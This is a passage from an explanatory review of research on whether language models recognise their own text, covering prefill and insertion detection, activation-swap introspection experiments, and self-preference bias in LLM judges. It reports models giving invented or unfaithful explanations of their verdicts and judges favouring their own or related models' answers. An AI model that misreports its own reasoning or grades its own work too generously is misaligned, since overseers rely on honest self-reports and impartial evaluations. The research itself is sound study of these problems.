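- **No inserted opening.** Llama had chosen its own food and normally gave the correct verdict. After the swap, its stored topic was haggis, which didn't match its answer, and it wrongly reported an insertion. The researchers could produce this error in all eight subjects, though the best moment for the swap varied.
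- **An inserted opening about haggis.** Llama normally noticed. After the swap, the stored topic matched the opening and Llama mostly stopped reporting it. Across the five subjects tested, the probability of "PREFILLED" had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The verdict therefore depends on comparing the answer with a stored topic. The swap worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer, just before it began its analysis. Llama must have made the comparison at that point, because the swap could not have changed a judgement formed while it was writing.

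The researchers then divided the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the full effect. Llama's report therefore seems to depend on a different internal route from the one that links surprise to its confidence. But some information about surprise could lie outside the directions the researchers found. The separation may also be specific to this question, because steering along an entropy direction did change Llama's claims about summaries from other conversations.

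Llama's stated reasons do not reliably describe this process. In one transcript, it correctly reported an insertion, but its explanation was that a phrase about a summer sky was more poetic than its usual tone. The swaps suggest that it was responding to a mismatch of topic, which its explanation did not include.

### Words that Claude did not mean to say

Lindsey had found something similar in Claude a few months earlier, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident.

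Claude could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using traces of what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He added the difference to Claude's activations on the original sentence and asked the question again. Claude now often said that it had meant to write the word, and sometimes invented a reason. The text of the conversation hadn't changed, so Claude must have relied at least partly on its earlier activations.

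Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. In two controls, adding the activations for an unrelated word or adding those for "bread" after the inserted answer didn't have the same effect. Among the nine Claude models in the main comparison, the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly past the middle layer. Adding the activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, where Lindsey's other tests of introspection worked best, had no effect here. Lindsey stresses that all these abilities are unreliable.

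Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined one of those other tests, in which a model reports whether someone has injected a concept into its activations. They added a condition that used only the wording of the prompt to push four open models towards a concept. The models still often reported an injection, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

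Claude's reaction to "bread" was more specific than that, since an unrelated word didn't produce it. But Claude may have checked only whether the word fitted its earlier activations, without representing them as its own intentions. Singh and colleagues argue that a system can use its internal states without representing anything about them. A model also relies on its activations when it classifies a review as positive, which isn't usually called introspection.

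### Reacting without reporting

Later Claude models can sometimes identify longer insertions. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about matters of taste, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it always answered the same way. They inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier reply.

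When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never labelled its own text as inserted. Different instructions raised its detection of inserted reasoning to as much as 95%, so the lower figures understate what it can do. Warning models in advance also produced more false alarms.

Models often went back to their original preference without identifying the insertion. When the inserted text was an earlier reply, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases. Across eight models, the correlation between detecting insertions and resisting them was only 0.08. Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often after another model had rephrased it, but the rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference.

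Some of the successes had little to do with style. In one set of coding transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's replies. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded, much as models in earlier experiments claimed the better of two answers. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue a conversation with replaced replies, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 commented on the replacements, and only rarely.

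Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, interfered more crudely, by replacing every "the" that 19 open models wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as they answered factual questions. For all 19 models, average entropy over the next eight tokens was 0.16 to 0.92 nats higher than in normal answers. Yet in fewer than 0.1% of replies did the models say that a word had been replaced. They remarked on the odd word in 1 to 46% of replies, but often blamed a typo or the user, and one claimed it had been "trying to be playful".

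The size of the rise in entropy didn't predict how often a model remarked on the odd word. GPT-OSS 20B had the largest rise but remarked on the word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5 14B did so in 46% with a rise of only 0.38 nats. Even a model of about 2 billion parameters reacted, with a rise of 0.31 nats, though models of that size had no advantage on their own text in the cross-reading experiment. Reacting to an absurd word is therefore a much more basic ability than distinguishing one's own answers from another chatbot's.

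### Is it recognition?

Low entropy might only mean that a text is typical of what the model writes. Someone who has read hundreds of detective novels can guess how a scene in a new one will continue without believing they wrote it. This familiarity could also affect how a model grades answers.

The cross-reading design rules out that one model's answers are easy for every model to predict. The controls for layout and character show that the chat format and the default voice can't fully explain the result. But none of these show whether a model is more confident because it recognises its own text or because that text is typical for it, since in every case the model's own text was probably also the most typical. The comparison with the base version doesn't settle this either, because post-training changes which texts are typical for a model.

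Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for the simpler explanation. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, and whenever it was unsure of the next word, a small chat version of Llama 3 supplied one. After a few of these words, most of them near the start, the base model's branching factor dropped sharply. Another model's words had made it more confident, so a model can have low entropy without reading its own text.

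Yang and colleagues also replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens. In both base and chat models, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model kept writing. So base models also tend to become more confident as their own text accumulates, even though they showed no advantage in the cross-reading tests.

A model sometimes finds other text more predictable than its own. When Ardoin and colleagues measured perplexity without showing the source article, Mistral's Ministral model tended to assign lower perplexity to the BBC's summaries than to its own. Choosing the summary with lower perplexity would have correctly identified Ministral's only 32% of the time. They suggest that Ministral may have seen the BBC texts in training. Llama similarly has very low entropy on famous passages that it classifies as not its own.

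One result from Asvin G. and Lindsey is harder to explain by typicality. They had Llama read conversations in which the Assistant's replies were written by either Llama or a Qwen model, in the same layout. Llama's activations tracked surprise and entropy in both cases, but the directions for its own text were nearly perpendicular to those for Qwen's. If Llama's own text were merely more predictable, we would expect lower values along the same directions. However, the Qwen model had only 3 billion parameters, so its replies probably differed from Llama's in quality as well as authorship.

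A more direct test would use texts by other writers that are as predictable to the model as its own. If the model's entropy and activations were the same for both, typicality would be enough to explain the effect. If they still differed, the model would be responding to something more specific to its own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not run this test. Their results count as implicit recognition, but they don't establish that the model represents the text as its own.

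The five models in the cross-reading experiment are also well behind those of late 2026, and the researchers acknowledged in May that they were already behind. The effect grew with model size, which suggests it could be larger in today's models, but that trend comes from comparing different model families and stops at 72 billion parameters. The prompts were simple questions, whereas models now often work as agents, with their own words mixed with files, search results and the output of other programs. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't know whether the effect persists when a model's own text and other text alternate so quickly.

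## Judges that favour text from their own family

A model that easily predicts its own text might also rate it more highly. Researchers can test this because language models now grade much of what other models write. These models, called judges, score one or more answers to a question or pick the best one. Developers use judges, which are much cheaper than human graders, to rank models and to choose answers for training, so a judge's preferences can influence leaderboards and future models.

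Judges usually aren't told who wrote the answers or asked to guess. If a judge still favours its own answers more than their quality deserves, it may have recognised them unprompted. But it may just favour predictable text, or be bad at grading questions it can't answer itself.

### The claimed link with recognition

Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 which of two news summaries they preferred, using the same kinds of pairs as in their recognition test. GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.71 for one-sentence summaries and 0.91 for highlights. Human readers also preferred GPT-4's summaries, but only 57% of the time over GPT-3.5's and 63% over Llama 2's. GPT-4 therefore seems to have overrated its own summaries, though its scores also include comparisons with human summaries, which the readers didn't judge.

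The researchers then compared preference with recognition in versions of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on different tasks:

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | One sentence: recognition | One sentence: preference | Highlights: recognition | Highlights: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
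| The summary with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The two scores are almost perfectly correlated. Panickssery and colleagues present this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

The table also fits a simpler explanation. The training and test questions had nearly the same format, with two summaries and "1" or "2" as the answer. GPT-3.5 may have learned one way of choosing, such as picking the longer summary, and applied it to all such questions. In that case, training it to pick its own summaries would raise both scores even if recognition had no effect on preference.

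Even before training, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the summaries it was more confident it had written, with correlations of about 0.4. But the preference could have caused the confidence, because models often identify the text they rate higher as their own.

### Predictability as the cause

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argue that judges favour text they find predictable (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so such a judge would favour its own text even without recognising it.

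They used conversations from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Their measure of bias compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of them. They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 42.5% of those. The difference of 52 percentage points is the largest among the eight models tested.

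To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues measured the perplexity of both answers for six small open models. Most of the models favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. When the gap in perplexity was similar, it made little difference to most of the models' preferences whether one of the answers was their own. The researchers couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they couldn't get its perplexities.

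*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that an answer's style and the judge's post-training data both influence self-preference. This fits the predictability explanation, since post-training changes which text is predictable to a model, but it would also fit recognition.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, examined both explanations using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no bias. On coding tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20. This is partly because a strong model's few mistakes are hard for any judge to spot. But when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were compared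 only on tests that both had failed, the ratio was still 5.5.

For nine open judges, the researchers also split the results by whether the judge identified its own text when asked:

| Task | Ratio when the judge identified its text | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Code | 1.88 | 0.72 |

The coding result is some of the best evidence for a link with recognition, but a judge that overrates its own code might both identify the code as its own and mark it as correct. Splitting the results by perplexity gave some support to the other explanation. On the medical conversations, which were checked by a vote among judges rather than by a program, the ratio was 1.03 for the most predictable quarter of the texts and 0.17 for the least predictable. The estimates for the other two tasks were too imprecise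 to compare.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A judge that can't solve a problem may also struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it guesses, it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer, and many earlier measurements counted every such choice as self-preference. For example, GPT-4's 42.5% agreement in the Chatbot Arena pairs is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the two answers in most of those 278 pairs were about equally good, a judge that guessed on them would still score about 0.45 on Wataoka and colleagues' measure without favouring itself.

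Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduced a control for this:

1. They find a question where the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than a rival's.
2. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the rival's.
3. They replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to that rival, and record the probability again.
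4. They subtract the second probability from the first.

A judge that is only guessing should vote for its own wrong answers about as often as for other models' wrong answers. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, so only 20 points of the 54.1% are specific to its own text.

The researchers applied the control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and *Beyond the Surface*. Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. That is a share of the bias, not of the pairs. It is also an average in which negative results offset positive ones, so it hides large differences between judges and tasks:

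| Judge and task | Own losing answer | Another model's losing answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, everyday requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, everyday requests | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, everyday requests | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, maths | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
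| GPT-4, news highlights | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The exam questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects, and the everyday requests come from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions. Bias remained on both, as well as on translation and on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges still favoured their own wrong answers by a statistically significant amount. The larger Qwen2.5 models showed the most consistent bias. Qwen2.5's bias on MMLU grew from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter version to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

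In the last row, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' losing summaries over their own losing ones by 18 to 23 points on both kinds of news summary. News summarisation, the task that first suggested a link between recognition and self-preference, therefore shows no self-preference under this control. However, each test used only 59 to 173 losing summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost.

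A judge may also vote for its own wrong exam answer, B, over another model's C because it mistakes B for the correct answer. Roytburg and colleagues partly checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise, so such mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining bias.

The substitutes could still be better or worse than the judge's answers, because the control requires only that both lose to the same rival. On average they were well matched, with a correlation of 0.85 between the judges' overall success rates and those of the models that supplied the substitutes.

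### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, asked whether judges favour their relatives. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no judge graded its own output. With four families there are six possible pairs, and every judge saw every pair in both orders for 194 prompts:

194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments

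The winner of a comparison gets 1 point of support and the loser gets 0. If the judge picks a different winner when the order of the two answers changes, each answer gets 0.5. A family's support from a judge is its average score over all its comparisons.

The obvious way to measure a judge's bias is to subtract its average support for the other families from its support for its own. But that mixes bias with quality. Yi's answers were the weakest overall, so even a biased Yi judge might not rate them above the others. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497. A judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2, so its average for the other three was (2 − 0.497) / 3, or 0.501. The naive measure is therefore

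0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004

and the Yi judge looks unbiased. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. The other three judges gave the same Yi answers an average of only 0.421, so the lift from having a Yi judge is

0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. Qwen had the opposite problem. Its answers were the strongest, which made its judge look about twice as biased as it was:

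| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift | Naive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | about 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | about 0.06 |

All four families show a lift of between 3.4 and 8.4 points. (Llama's lift differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.) Controlling for quality and length did not reduce the lift, and neither did adding the verdicts of human readers who had compared some of the same answers without knowing who wrote them. But the readers often disagreed with each other, so small differences in quality could still contribute to the lift.

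The measured lift may be too low, because the judges' choices often depended on the order of the answers. They chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the answers were swapped, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Random inconsistency can't explain Gemma's rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. Scoring these cases as ties cancels the effect of order but also hides any real preference. Among pairs where the judge chose the same winner in both orders, the average lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7, but those pairs aren't a representative sample.

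Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average surprisal per token was 0.69 nats for answers from the judge's own family and 1.38 nats for the others (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When they added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Same-family answers had 35% higher odds of support before this adjustment and 12% higher odds after it.

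The 61% doesn't measure how much of the preference predictability causes. The same standard of clarity could shape both what a family's models write and what they reward. Answers that meet it would be predictable and highly rated even if predictability had no effect on the grade. The remaining 12% could reflect recognition, shared tastes or an imperfect measure of predictability.

### Newer and larger judges

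Those four families date from 2024. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so this method also keeps the answer fixed.

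All eight judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and removing the scoring criteria from the instructions made little difference. Rising one place means beating one more of the seven rivals, so 1.22 places is equivalent to a rise of about 17 percentage points in win rate in pairwise comparisons. That is larger than the advantage older models gave to text from their own family, though the tasks and methods differ.

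Judges also favoured answers from their own family, by 1.27 places over judges from other families. This average includes each model's verdict on its own answer, and Ansari and colleagues say that they can't separate the two effects. Their published averages do allow a rough estimate. Let *a* be the number of places by which a model ranks its own answer above where other families' judges rank it, and *s* the same figure for the other model in its family. If the family average gives both equal weight, then

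a − s/7 = 1.22

(a + s) / 2 = 1.27

The first equation subtracts s/7 because the relative is one of the seven outside judges. Solving the equations gives about 1.4 places for *a* and 1.2 for *s*. A judge therefore seems to favour its relative's answers almost as much as its own, which suggests most of the preference is for features the whole family shares.

Those features may include medical opinions as well as style. A model that tends to recommend one treatment may also mark down answers that recommend another. Doctors haven't finished grading the answers, so it isn't yet known how often the judges' preferences were wrong.

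In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference. They paired answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. A judge's score was the rate at which it chose its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it chose any given answer both times when other models had written the pair. Scores ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

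Some of these differences could come from the answers themselves. The baseline doesn't show how other judges rated LongCat's answers against the same rivals. If most judges liked LongCat's style more than the two scoring models did, LongCat would look biased just for sharing that preference. But if Claude's result reflects a real tendency, a model could recognise its own text and still mark it down.

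### What happens when the judge sees a label

If recognition affects grades, telling a judge which text is its own should affect them too. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labelling the summaries with model names. With correct names, GPT-4 gave its own one-sentence summaries a preference score of 0.73. With the names swapped, the score fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 favoured the summary that carried its name. On the highlights, swapping the names made little difference: the score was 0.94 with correct names and 0.89 with swapped names.

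Labelling text with a model's name also introduces that model's reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues avoided this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They also removed each model's wording by having ten models select story ingredients instead of writing stories. Each model chose the 20 most useful from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. The models did this 30 times each, and all ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

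A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. Most of this difference arose because nearly every judge scored some models' selections higher than others'. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Including those two judges raised it to 0.18 points, but a version of the analysis that let the bias vary between judges found no significant effect.

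Chae and colleagues regard this as evidence against the predictability explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But the sentences were worded the same whoever had selected them, and the researchers shuffled their order, so a judge's own selections may have had much the same perplexity for it as any others. Judges didn't favour their own choices once their own wording was gone, which either explanation would predict.

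For the labelled test, the researchers took pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection under both labels:

| Who made the selection | Score as "your own selection" | Score as "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled "your own" than when they were labelled "another language model". The label shifted the score by about 0.43 points, whether or not it was true. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores under "your own" and lower scores under "another language model". Only the increase was clear for Claude Opus 4.7, and only the decrease for GPT-5.5.

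The effect was smaller on full research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points out of 10. The label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the real name of the model that wrote each answer in the medical rankings, self-preference fell by only 0.09 places. Perhaps this is because the judges already strongly favoured their own answers without names. A model may also fail to recognise its exact name, as when GPT-5 rejected "gpt-5" as fake, a problem that the label "your own" avoids.

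### Family preference as evidence of recognition

The results of Roytburg and colleagues and of Awuni and colleagues mostly agree when both are in percentage points, although Roytburg and colleagues attribute most self-preference to bad judging and Awuni and colleagues found family preference everywhere they looked. The 10.4% is a share of a very large starting figure, because the older measure counted every vote for the judge's own losing answer. On everyday requests, where that figure was about 40%, the control left 4.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 6.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Awuni and colleagues, who used similar requests and models from the same families, found lifts of 7.6, 3.4 and 8.4 points. The two scales aren't identical, but both sets of results suggest a modest preference on open-ended tasks. The near-zero results came mainly from maths and code, which Awuni and colleagues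 didn't test.

The two experiments also differ in their controls: Awuni and colleagues keep the answer and change the judge, while Roytburg and colleagues keep the judge and change the answer. In the second design, the substitute answers apparently could come from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen text, a substitute from another Qwen model would get some of the same advantage, and the subtraction would remove it. Roytburg and colleagues' control can therefore miss a family preference that Awuni and colleagues' would detect.

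Family preference is probably real, but it is weak evidence that models recognise their own output. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* favoured text they hadn't written, so the preference doesn't depend on a judge correctly identifying its own work. A judge might mistake a related model's text for its own, since even trained classifiers have trouble separating models from one family. But much of the effect is associated with how predictable the text is, and a judge can favour predictable text without judging who wrote it.

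The label experiments show that a belief about authorship can change a grade, but not that judges form such a belief when nobody mentions authorship. The coding results of Pombal and colleagues come closest to showing this, but the researchers had to ask the judges separately whether they recognised the text. A clearer test would compare answers of equal quality that are equally predictable to the judge, some from its own family and some not. If the judge still preferred its own family's answers, predictability couldn't explain the preference, though shared tastes still might.
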